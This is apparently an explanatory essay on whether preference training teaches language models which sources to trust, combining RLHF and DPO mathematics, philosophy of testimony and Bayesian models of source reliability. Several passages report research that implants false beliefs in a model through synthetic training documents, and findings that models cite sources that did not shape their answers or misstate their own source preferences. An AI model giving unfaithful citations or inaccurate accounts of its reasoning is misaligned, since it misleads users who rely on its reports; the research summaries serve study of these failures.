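# Does preference training teach language models which sources to trust?

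## What does it mean for a language model to trust a source?

*Source trust* is the extent to which a language model's answer moves toward a claim because of who made it. The source may be a person, a newspaper, an agency or a website. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns from trillions of words that vary widely in quality, from court records and encyclopedias to forum threads and advertising copy. Developers then tune it on judgments of which of two answers is better. Source trust matters because people use the resulting assistants to look things up.

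Suppose a user asks an assistant for a town councillor's birth date, and a search returns forty social media posts and an entry in the town's civil registry. The posts, all copied from one earlier post, give 12 March 1961, while the registry gives 21 March 1961. An answer of 21 March suggests that the registry's name influenced the assistant, and an answer of 12 March suggests that the number of posts did. If the assistant gives the registry's date and adds that the posts share a single origin, it has also taken account of where the copies came from. A refusal to choose would show very little, since some models decline to answer regardless of the sources.

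A single answer can only suggest that a model trusts a source. The model may have given the registry's date because the registry entry came last in the prompt, or because the councillor's birthday appeared in its training text. To find out whether the source's name caused the answer, an experimenter has to change the name and keep everything else the same.

### Three senses of trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), a model has *internalized* a statement from its training text if it treats the statement as true when answering later questions. For example, a model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would send a visitor who wanted to see the tower to Rome. In this sense, a model trusts one source more than another if it internalizes the first source's statements more, even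 if neither source is mentioned when a user later asks a question.

A model can also give more or less weight to a named source in its prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measure this with 7,440 conflicts much like the one about the councillor. The people, buildings and events are fictional, so no model can remember the right answer. Each conflict consists of two tables that disagree on one attribute, such as a date of birth. The experimenters first show both tables without naming any source and record the probability of answer A. They then attribute one table to, say, a civil registry and the other to an account such as @GrantedMortal7505, and record the probability again. The source preference is the difference:

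$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt without source names and $C'$ is the same prompt with them. If adding the names raises the probability of the registry's date from 0.50 to 0.80, the preference is 0.30. The subtraction removes the model's existing tendency to choose that date, and presenting the tables in both orders for every conflict offsets any bias toward the first table. The preference measures how much influence a name has, not whether the name deserves it.

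An assistant that writes with references also chooses which sources to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations, where the cited passage supports the sentence, from faithful ones, where the answer depended on the passage. A model that has the capital of Germany stored in its parameters can write "Berlin" and then cite any document that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the document had no influence on the answer.

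### Why evidence about one sense does not settle another

A model can internalize a source's claims in training even if it gives that source little weight in a prompt, so prompt tests alone can mispredict the effect of training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, for instance that the usual oven temperature for cakes is 450°F. In one variant, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily identified them as false, but training on them still implanted the claims. The notice weakened belief only in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

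Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to feature well-known people and institutions, fictional but believable ones, or none at all. These changes did not affect how firmly the models held the claim. This is weaker evidence against source trust than it looks, because all the documents in each version argued for the same claim. The model never had to choose between a credible document and a dubious one that contradicted it.

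A model can use a claim from its prompt in an answer but abandon it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues found that persuasive prompts led models to use a false claim in practical tasks, but that the models often dropped it once a second model argued against it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an ordinary model still held the false fact after two rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47 to 55% for models further trained on such facts.

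Counting the outlets an assistant cites is a poor way to tell which outlets shaped its answers. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there. This happened for 9 to 15% of the cited sentences they tested on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for about 3% on a fourth set drawn from the web.

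The sources a model says it prefers do not always match the ones it chooses. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models which sources they preferred, then had them choose between items with identical content but different source names. Agreement between the two rankings varied widely. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but accounts with more followers when choosing. Schuster and colleagues made a similar comparison across 195 combinations of model and source contrast. Direct questions mostly gave a stronger preference in the same direction, but in 38 cases the direction reversed.

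### From base model to assistant

A language model could learn which sources to trust at any stage of training. Pretraining usually comes first, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on tuning language models. In this stage, developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over some 5 to 50 trillion tokens. The result is a *base model*, which continues text. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting what the text says next, even when the text repeats a common error.

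Everything after that is *post-training*. It normally begins with instruction tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to produce those responses. Usually the training signal comes only from the words of the response, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, completes the sentence about 2006 with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

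In *preference training*, which comes next, a person (or now often another model) compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running tests on code. No one has to judge which answer reads better, but the reward is still narrow. Khan and Bhuyan compared a 7-billion-parameter model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with such rewards. Rewarding right answers had not taught the agents to point to the text those answers came from, and they misattributed their answers about as often as the original model did. The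 samples were large enough to detect a change of roughly seven percentage points.

By Lambert's estimates, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 100,000 preference comparisons in 2022 and Tülu 3 about a million in 2024, while the field has since moved much of its computing effort to verifiable rewards and to training on long tasks with tools. Because a 2026 assistant has been through several kinds of training, the fact that it favours the civil registry does not by itself show which stage is responsible. Lambert also argues that post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains. On that view, preference training would only need to get the model to apply the knowledge it already has about which sources are good.

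### How a preference becomes a training signal

The usual starting point is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, sets it out, each item has a hidden strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number, positive or negative. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ this gives

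$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference matters: adding ten to both scores changes nothing.

Nobody observes these scores, so developers estimate them. They take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters $\phi$ of this *reward model* until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing

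$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. If the reward model scores the rejected answer one point too high, that pair contributes a loss of 1.31. If it puts the preferred answer one point ahead, the loss falls to 0.31. In RLHF, the assistant then learns by trial and error to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

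Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Under that penalty, the ideal tuned model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. Turning the equation around expresses the score through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

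$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log R(y_w)-\log R(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad R(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

The symbols $x$, $y_w$, $y_l$, $D$, $\mathbb{E}$ and $\sigma$ have the same meanings as above. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the instruction-tuned model. $R(y)$ is the first probability divided by the second. $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method keeps the model in training close to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so $R(y_w)$ and $R(y_l)$ both equal one and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving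 that of the rejected one, the loss drops to about 0.626.

No term in these formulas represents a source. $x$ can include the registry entry and the forty posts, and an answer can mention the registry, but the training signal applies to the answer as a whole.

### Reliability, credibility and frequency

The councillor's case involves three properties that are easy to confuse. *Reliability* is how often a source's claims on a given kind of matter are true. A registry that gets 98 birth dates in 100 right is reliable on birth dates, but it may be unreliable on occupations if nobody updates them. *Credibility* is how believable a source seems to those who judge it, whether or not it is reliable. Schuster and colleagues draw on earlier research to distinguish presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties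 report. A forged registry page has high presumed credibility. *Frequency* is how often a claim appears, whoever makes it. In the councillor's case, one claim outnumbers the other forty to one.

Frequency can be good evidence when reports are *independent*, meaning that they do not copy one another or share one origin. Forty clerks who had each inspected the birth certificate would outweigh one registry entry with a typing error, but the forty posts are not independent. Reliability, credibility and frequency often favor the same answer, because reliable official figures also look credible and get copied. A model that answers correctly in such cases could be following any of the three, so we can tell which one it follows only when they favor different answers.

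Rafailov and colleagues write that if half of all people believe some misconception, a model should be aware of it but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers. Developers seem to hope that preference training will keep the assistant from repeating misconceptions as often as they appear in its training text.

We can test whether preference training teaches a model which sources to trust by giving the model the same conflicting claims immediately before and after training. We measure how far its answer moves when a claim's attribution changes from a less reliable source to a more reliable one, and separately how far it moves when someone adds copies of a claim with no new source behind them. The question is whether training increases the effect of reliability relative to the effect of repetition. If both grew together, that would not count as success. How large the effect of reliability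 should be depends on how often each source is right. Training could also make the model more responsive to names that merely sound official, and a test that only compared registries with anonymous accounts could not distinguish this from responsiveness to reliability.

Preference labels are an odd way to teach a model which sources to trust. Lambert's *Preference Data* explains that labellers compare complete answers, that the chosen answer is often merely better than its rival and not correct, and that even a rating on an eight-point scale is reduced to a win or loss. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things the resulting score has to compress. Suppose the preferred answer gives 21 March, credits the civil registry and takes one sentence, while the rejected answer gives 12 March and takes a paragraph. The label fits "follow civil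 registries", but it fits "follow official-sounding names", "be brief" and "choose the later date" just as well. Other pairs would have to rule out the alternatives, and whether they do depends on what the labellers happened to reward.

Preference training therefore teaches models about sources only indirectly, and it can teach them something no labeller intended. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tuned models with DPO to choose between products. The labels depended only on which product better met the request, yet the models came to favour the shop whose name had most often appeared with the better product, even when both products met the request equally well.

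## When is it reasonable to believe what a source says?

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for anything people learn from the word of others. This includes what they learn from a passer-by who gives the time, a textbook or the civil registry's entry for the town councillor, as well as from evidence in court. People know even their own birth dates only through testimony. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that most philosophers on both sides of the modern dispute agree that testimony gives knowledge, but disagree about how and when it does.

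*Reductionists* hold that perception, memory and ordinary inference can justify relying on testimony. On this view, a hearer needs grounds other than the speaker's own word for thinking the speaker reliable. *Anti-reductionists*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, treat testimony as a source of warrant in itself, so a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is some reason for doubt. A reductionist assistant would need evidence that the registry was reliable before using its entry, while an anti-reductionist assistant could believe the first date it found, even in an anonymous post, until it had a reason for doubt.

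### The case for believing by default

Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, observed that infants trust other people the most and adults the least. He argued that if this trust came from experience, it would increase with age.

The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady challenged Hume's argument itself. Hume held that people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Coady asked who had found this. A person working alone has checked only a tiny fraction of the reports she relies on, and she has probably never surveyed a coastline or watched blood circulate. If Hume meant the findings of humanity as a whole, she knows of them only because other people told her, so Hume is assuming the reliability he set out to establish.

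Goldman (2001) suggests in *Experts* that this apparent dead end helped lead philosophers to treat trust as a basic entitlement. He quotes one of them, Tyler Burge, who holds that a person is "entitled to accept as true something that is presented as true" if they understand the claim and have no stronger reason to reject it. On Burge's account, this entitlement does not rest on sense experience at all, so it is not a finding about how honest people are.

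Goldman doubts that the evidence is so thin. A small child mostly hears people talk about things in plain view, such as a cat, and can see that the speaker is looking at them too. The child could therefore learn from experience that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman does not argue strongly for this suggestion. It also requires the child to see what speakers are talking about, which a language model trained only on text cannot do.

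### Fricker's charge of gullibility

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the default rule "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She argues that someone's asserting a claim does not by itself justify believing it, because people quite often say false things, through dishonesty or honest error. If a significant share of one kind of thing lacks some property, it is irrational to infer that the next example has it merely because it is of that kind.

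Fricker answers Coady by distinguishing two kinds of reduction. A *global* reduction would show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on any testimony. She agrees that this is hopeless, because everyone learns a language and a picture of the world by simply trusting adults for years. A *local* reduction only has to show that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular claim. The hearer may use anything else she knows, including what she learned from other people, but not the word of the speaker she is assessing. A user could therefore check a sample of the registry's entries against hospital records, even though those records are testimony too.

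Fricker's definition of trustworthiness requires a speaker to be both sincere and competent on the matter. A speaker is competent if the claim would be true were they to assert it sincerely. Fricker uses this conditional because she wants competence to be a property of the source itself, which a hearer cannot establish just by knowing the answer. If competence required only that the speaker did not in fact sincerely assert a falsehood, anyone who already knew that the councillor was born on 21 March could call every sincere source of that date competent, including one that had guessed. Schuster and colleagues used fictional people for much the same reason.

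According to Fricker, a hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere, and that even a stranger is right about everyday matters such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. On subjects where people often go wrong, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. The hearer must also be *monitoring* the speaker throughout, which means she would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness. Critics reply that monitoring is of little use if people are bad at spotting liars.

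A speaker's track record is one reason to trust them, but Fricker thinks it is better to understand why they made the claim. She illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken whose feeder comes every day until the day she comes to kill it. The chicken could rely only on the feeder's excellent record because it didn't know what she wanted.

### What speaker and hearer each contribute

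The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in *It Takes Two to Tango* (2006) that both camps place requirements on only one party, the speaker or the hearer. She thinks the speaker's statement must be reliable and the hearer must also have some positive reason to accept it. In one example, a man walking in a forest sees an alien drop a book. It looks like a diary in English, and its first sentence reports that tigers have eaten some of the author's companions. The sentence is true and the author is reliable, but the man knows nothing about these aliens. For all he knows, they write their diaries as fiction or use English words to mean something else. Lackey concludes that it would be irrational for him to believe the sentence, even though he has no particular reason to doubt it.

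The speaker can also fail. A user might have excellent reasons to trust the registry on a day when a careless clerk has invented an entry. If the invented date happens to be right, the user has a true belief only by luck. Christopoulos (2019), in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that views which combine the two camps still suffer in various ways from the problems that prompted them. Lackey's division is still useful for language models, because a model's handling of a source and the source's reliability can fail independently.

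### A novice facing rival experts

Default trust does not help when sources contradict each other. Goldman observes that a hearer may start out entitled to believe each of two disagreeing experts, but cannot end up entitled to believe both. To choose between them, the hearer has to learn something about them. Even an anti-reductionist can accept that what a hearer learns about a source matters. For example, someone sitting in a parked car with her eyes closed might reasonably believe a voice describing the passing traffic, until she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

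Goldman considers how a novice who has no opinions on a subject, or none worth relying on, can choose between two people who both claim to be experts. He discusses five kinds of evidence. The first is the experts' own arguments. A novice usually cannot judge their premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This is some evidence that the one who answers them all knows more, though a well-coached witness can give the same impression. The second kind of evidence is agreement from other experts, and the third is appraisal by people qualified to judge experts, which includes degrees and professional licences.

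The fourth kind of evidence is a source's interests and biases. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can take this difference into account without knowing any pharmacology.

Goldman thinks the fifth kind, track records, may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can often check an expert's past answers even if they couldn't have judged them at the time, because a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must have some special knowledge or method. Once novices have identified a few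 experts in this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

In the councillor's case, the prompt contains forty posts that agree and the registry's name, which is something like a credential. The assistant would have to learn about any track record from elsewhere, such as its training.

### Whether followers add support

Agreement is the weakest of these kinds of evidence when the people who agree are just following someone else. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, even though each disciple is exactly as reliable as the guru. Likewise, a rumour is no more credible because another person has repeated it.

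The argument holds even if the disciple sometimes disagrees with the guru. Suppose a disciple adopts the guru's opinion 80% of the time, whether the opinion is true or false. The disciple's agreement then gives a listener no further evidence that the opinion is true. Agreement is evidence only if the disciple is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A colleague without separate access to the facts could meet this condition by checking the guru's reasons for flaws. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent, so creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists just by outnumbering them.

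In a comment that Goldman prints, John Pollock objected that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may presume there is none. Goldman answers that this presumption is doubtful because people who work in the same field very often share influences. It seems even more doubtful for web pages, which often copy one another.

David Coady raises a different objection in *When experts disagree*, where he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain this objection with the example of a weather forecaster in Porto Alegre, Brazil. If sensible local people repeat the forecast because they know how often the forecaster has been right, their agreement gives a newcomer more reason to believe it, even though none of them has looked at a weather map. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they are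 poor at forecasting the weather themselves.

Lackey made a similar point in 2013, and Barnett replies in *Belief Dependence* with an example about a logic exam. Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but only after considering whether Beth is good at logic. His agreement does seem to give some support to the answer, and Barnett explains this by saying that it reveals Chad's favourable opinion of Beth. An onlooker who already knows that opinion gains no further support from the copied answer, and would have had just as much reason to trust Beth if Chad had missed the exam.

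Barnett proposes, as a general test, that a second opinion adds no support if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. This seems the best account of the exchange, because it keeps Goldman's verdict on the guru and explains why the forecaster's admirers can count. The test also implies that sharing a method can make opinions redundant, just as sharing an origin can. Suppose millions of people tell a chick's sex by one method, which is 90% reliable and which nobody ever misapplies, while one person uses a different method that is equally good. Even if the millions have never met, anyone could have predicted that they would agree, so their verdict counts only once.

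An answer can also be unpredictable without being useful evidence. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless the die shows a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody could predict Chad's answer with certainty, but someone who already knows Beth's answer would learn from it only whether the die showed a six. The same is true of forty posts that copy one birth date with a few random typing errors. If people reposted the date because they knew the first poster to be careful, the reposts are some evidence about that poster, but they are not forty separate findings about the date.

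### A learner that has only text

These philosophers were all writing about people, who can check some of what they are told by looking for themselves. Fricker's closest case to a language model is a listener who treats speakers like barometers, noting which sounds go with which states of the world without regarding the speakers as agents who mean anything. She does not count what this listener learns as knowledge from testimony, and she expects the listener to find few useful correlations. A base model is worse off than this listener in one respect, because it can only match words with other words. But those words include many descriptions of liars, experts and honest mistakes, from which it could learn a good deal about when people tend to be wrong.

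Monitoring also requires a learner to act on what it knows about untrustworthy sources. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained identified the warning signs when questioned but did not respond to them while learning. This fails Fricker's test. It also fails Burge's, which allows trust by default only when there is no strong reason for doubt, because a notice that a document is false is such a reason.

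A text-only learner therefore needs a substitute for observation, and one candidate is *predictive success across documents*. If a weather office forecasts rain for Tuesday, and Wednesday's match reports and diaries mention a downpour, the forecast has passed a test much like the one in Goldman's eclipse example. A strict follower of Hume would object that this only checks testimony against more testimony. Fricker's local reductionism allows the check, provided that it does not rely on the weather office's own word. An anti-reductionist could accept the diaries by default and use them to judge the office.

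This check is weak when sources copy one another. A learner that scored each source by its agreement with everything else it had read would give the registry a low score for contradicting forty posts. It would be measuring conformity, and would penalize a source that was right when most of the others were wrong. The check works only where the later documents come from people who had some contact with the event, like the diarist who got wet.

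*Computation* avoids that problem because a calculation does not depend on what most documents report. If a post says the councillor was born on Monday, 12 March 1961, calendar arithmetic shows that something is wrong, since that day was a Sunday. Reductionists should welcome such checks as independent evidence about a source. For anti-reductionists, a failed calculation is the kind of stronger reason that cancels default trust. But arithmetic cannot establish when anyone was born, and success on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Fricker insists that people's reliability depends on the subject, so always getting the weekday right is little reason to trust a source about birth dates.

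*Tools* differ in the kind of evidence they add. A web search mostly returns more testimony, and many of the results may repeat a single source. Running a program is closer to observation. If a manual states that a command sorts a list, the assistant can run the command and check the result, much as Goldman's novice can see whether a mechanic's repair has worked. Fricker could count repeated successes toward the manual's track record. The assistant still has to trust the computer's output, but people have to trust their thermometers in the same way. An anti-reductionist would not require the test before believing the manual, though a failed test should change the assistant's mind. No program can test whether someone was born in 1961, so the best a tool can do there is find an older record.

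The human labels used in preference training are a kind of testimony. A person who marks one answer as better acts somewhat like Goldman's third group, the people who appraise experts. An anti-reductionist would let the learner accept the label unless it had grounds for doubt, such as evidence that labellers reward confident prose. A reductionist would first ask what the labeller knew. A label from someone who had looked up the birth certificate would give the model a link to the world that its text lacks, but a label from someone who just preferred the answer with the official name in it would not. By Barnett's test, a label that anyone could have predicted from the registry's name alone adds no evidence about the date, and neither do a thousand more labels given on the same basis.

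## How strongly should a source be believed?

Philosophers of testimony disagree about how much to trust a source by default, but much of what they say about comparing sources can be put into numbers using Bayes' rule. The rule relates the probability of a claim before seeing some evidence to its probability afterwards.

### From reliability to odds

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a factory has closed. The odds of a claim $h$ are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so even odds (a ratio of 1) mean a probability of 0.5. When a source $s$ asserts $h$, Bayes' rule gives

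$$\frac{P(h \mid s \text{ asserts } h)}{P(\neg h \mid s \text{ asserts } h)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} \times \frac{P(s \text{ asserts } h \mid h)}{P(s \text{ asserts } h \mid \neg h)}$$

Suppose the source is right with probability $r$ whichever answer is true. It then asserts $h$ with probability $r$ if $h$ is true and $1-r$ if $h$ is false, so its report multiplies the odds of $h$ by $r/(1-r)$. An agency that is right nine times in ten multiplies the odds by 9, and a social media account that is right six times in ten multiplies them by 1.5. A source that is right half the time leaves them unchanged, and a report from a source known to be usually wrong should lower them.

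The starting odds matter too. If the factory had only a 1% chance of closing, the agency's report raises that to about 8%. A reader can trust the agency as much as it deserves and still think this claim is probably false.

Suppose the odds are even before the agency reports that the factory has closed and three accounts post that it is open. If the posts are independent, they multiply the odds of "open" by $1.5^3$, or about 3.4. The odds of "closed" are then 9/3.4, or about 2.7, which is a probability of 0.73. If two of the accounts copied the third, the three posts count as one, and the probability that the factory has closed is 0.86. It takes six independent posts to outweigh the agency's report. The probability that the factory has closed is 0.54 with five posts and 0.44 with six.

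Frequency is therefore evidence to the extent that the reports are independent. In general, a second report $e_2$ that arrives after a first report $e_1$ multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{P(e_2 \mid e_1, h)}{P(e_2 \mid e_1, \neg h)}$$

If the second source always copies the first, it agrees with probability 1 whether the first is right or wrong, so its agreement leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman's disciple follows the guru 80% of the time regardless of the truth, so the ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Two reports are independent in the relevant sense if, once the true answer is fixed, knowing one does not help predict the other. The true answer has to be fixed because good sources often agree simply by being right. Two agencies with a reliability of 0.9 will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions even if they have never been in contact.

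### Many possible answers, and partial copies

Some questions, such as when a person was born, have more than two possible answers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, assume that a question has one true answer and $n$ false ones, and that a source that errs is equally likely to give any of the false ones. If the source is right with probability $r$, its report multiplies the odds of the stated answer over any particular rival by $nr/(1-r)$. With $n=1$, this is the formula for yes-or-no questions.

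The change makes independence far more important. Suppose everyone knows the year the town councillor was born, which leaves 364 wrong days. The odds still favour one agency with a reliability of 0.9 over one post with a reliability of 0.6 by six to one. But if two independent posts name the same day, the odds favour them over the agency by 91 to 1, because two people who make unrelated mistakes will rarely name the same wrong day. Mistaking a copied post for an independent one therefore causes a much larger error here than on a yes-or-no question.

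But real errors are not spread evenly. The councillor's two dates, 12 March and 21 March, differ only by swapped digits, a mistake two clerks could easily make independently. Agreement on an easy mistake is therefore much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Many reports are only partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite the standard result that $k$ measurements whose normally distributed errors have correlation $\rho$ are worth $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, forty measurements are worth fewer than two independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. The same researchers also calculate that three agreeing yes-or-no reports that share an origin, each right 65% of the time, are worth 3 independent reports at zero correlation, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at complete correlation.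 The common advice to count each origin once is therefore exact only for pure copies, and otherwise discards real evidence.

### Learning reliability from a record

So far the reliabilities have been given. Usually a reader has to estimate them, and the simplest evidence is a record of past claims that turned out right or wrong. If every reliability between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first, then after $c$ correct claims and $w$ wrong ones the expected reliability is

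$$E[r] = \frac{c+1}{c+w+2}$$

An agency that has been right nine times out of ten gets an estimated reliability of 10/12, or 0.83. Its next report should multiply the odds by 5, whereas a report from a source known to be right 90% of the time would multiply them by 9. The estimate gets closer to 90% as the record grows, so ninety right out of a hundred gives 0.89. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to compute correct answers for questions in which some reports are new observations and others only relay old ones, leaving the correct answer unchanged.

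Uncertainty about a source's reliability also makes its reports depend on each other. Two separate observations from the agency that was right nine times out of ten should multiply the odds by about 18, rather than 5 × 5 = 25, because if the agency is less reliable than its record suggests, both observations are weaker evidence.

For a source with no record, the formula gives a reliability of 0.5, so the source's claims don't change the odds that what it says is true. That is close to what a strict reductionist would want. An anti-reductionist could use the same mathematics with a higher starting value. For example, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, gave simulated reasoners an initial expected reliability of two-thirds, so a claim from an unknown source doubles the odds that the claim is true. Much of the philosophical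 dispute over default trust is then about this starting value, which becomes unimportant once the source has a long enough record.

A source's track record helps only if someone eventually finds out what was true. Von Sydow and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, whose results can later be compared with who turned out to be pregnant. They add that this treats the final outcome as certain, which raises the question of how anyone knows it.

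### Judging a source by what it says

Often a reader never finds out whether a claim was true, and can judge a source only by how plausible its claims are. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this case, which *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) explains. In the model, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. After hearing a report, the reader revises their belief in both the claim and the source's reliability.

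If a reader thinks a source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and the source asserts something that seemed only 10% likely, the claim's probability rises to 25% and the source's chance of being reliable falls to 17%. Had the claim seemed 90% likely, the source's chance of being reliable would have risen to 64%. Collins and colleagues found that people respond similarly, lowering their opinion of a source that makes an unexpected claim. Their participants judged sources such as a clinical nurse specialist and a drug addict, who recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough.

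Independent agreement can reverse this penalty. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in their chapter *Testimony*, call this "too odd not to be true". Suppose all answers are equally likely, each witness has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness picks an answer at random. With two answers, one witness raises the probability of the stated answer to 0.75, and a second who agrees raises it to 0.90. With a hundred answers, one witness raises it to only about 0.50, but a second who agrees raises it to 0.99, because two random picks would rarely match. In experiments by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, people's trust in a source fell after it supported an unlikely hypothesis, recovered as more reports came in, and fell again when the sources turned out to be dependent.

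The Swedish philosopher Erik Olsson developed a more flexible model, in which a source can have any reliability from 0 to 1. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, treat trust as a probability distribution over those values. The claim's odds change by the factor $r/(1-r)$, with the expected reliability in place of $r$. If $\tau(x)$ is the reader's current probability density for reliability $x$, and $p$ is the probability of the claim before the report, then the new density is

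$$\tau'(x) = \tau(x)\,\frac{x\,p + (1-x)(1-p)}{E[x]\,p + (1-E[x])(1-p)}$$

Suppose the agency that was right nine times out of ten now makes a claim with a prior probability of 1%. Its report raises that probability to about 5%. There is then a 5% chance that the agency has been right ten times out of eleven, and a 95% chance that it has been right nine times out of eleven. Averaging over these two cases lowers its expected reliability from 0.83 to 0.77.

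### How such updating can entrench a mistake

A reader whose beliefs are wrong may distrust the sources that could correct them. Suppose a reader knows nothing about the civil registry and is 90% sure that the councillor was born on 12 March, with 21 March as the only alternative. The registry correctly says 21 March. Because the reader's expected reliability for the registry is 0.5, the report leaves the belief unchanged but lowers that expected reliability to 0.37. The reader now expects the registry to be wrong more often than right, so when a clerk inspects the certificate again and the registry repeats 21 March, the reader takes this as evidence for 12 March. After two accurate reports, the reader's probability for the correct date has fallen from 10% to 6%.

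This result is partly due to a shortcut in Olsson's method. The method stores belief and trust separately after each report, so it loses the connection that if 21 March is correct, the registry has now been right twice. A full Bayesian calculation keeps that connection and leaves the probability of the correct date at 10%. Von Sydow and colleagues therefore describe the method as a heuristic used by "naive" Bayesians. But even with the full calculation, the user cannot tell from the registry's reports whether it is always right or always wrong, unless they know an outcome or start with some confidence in the registry.

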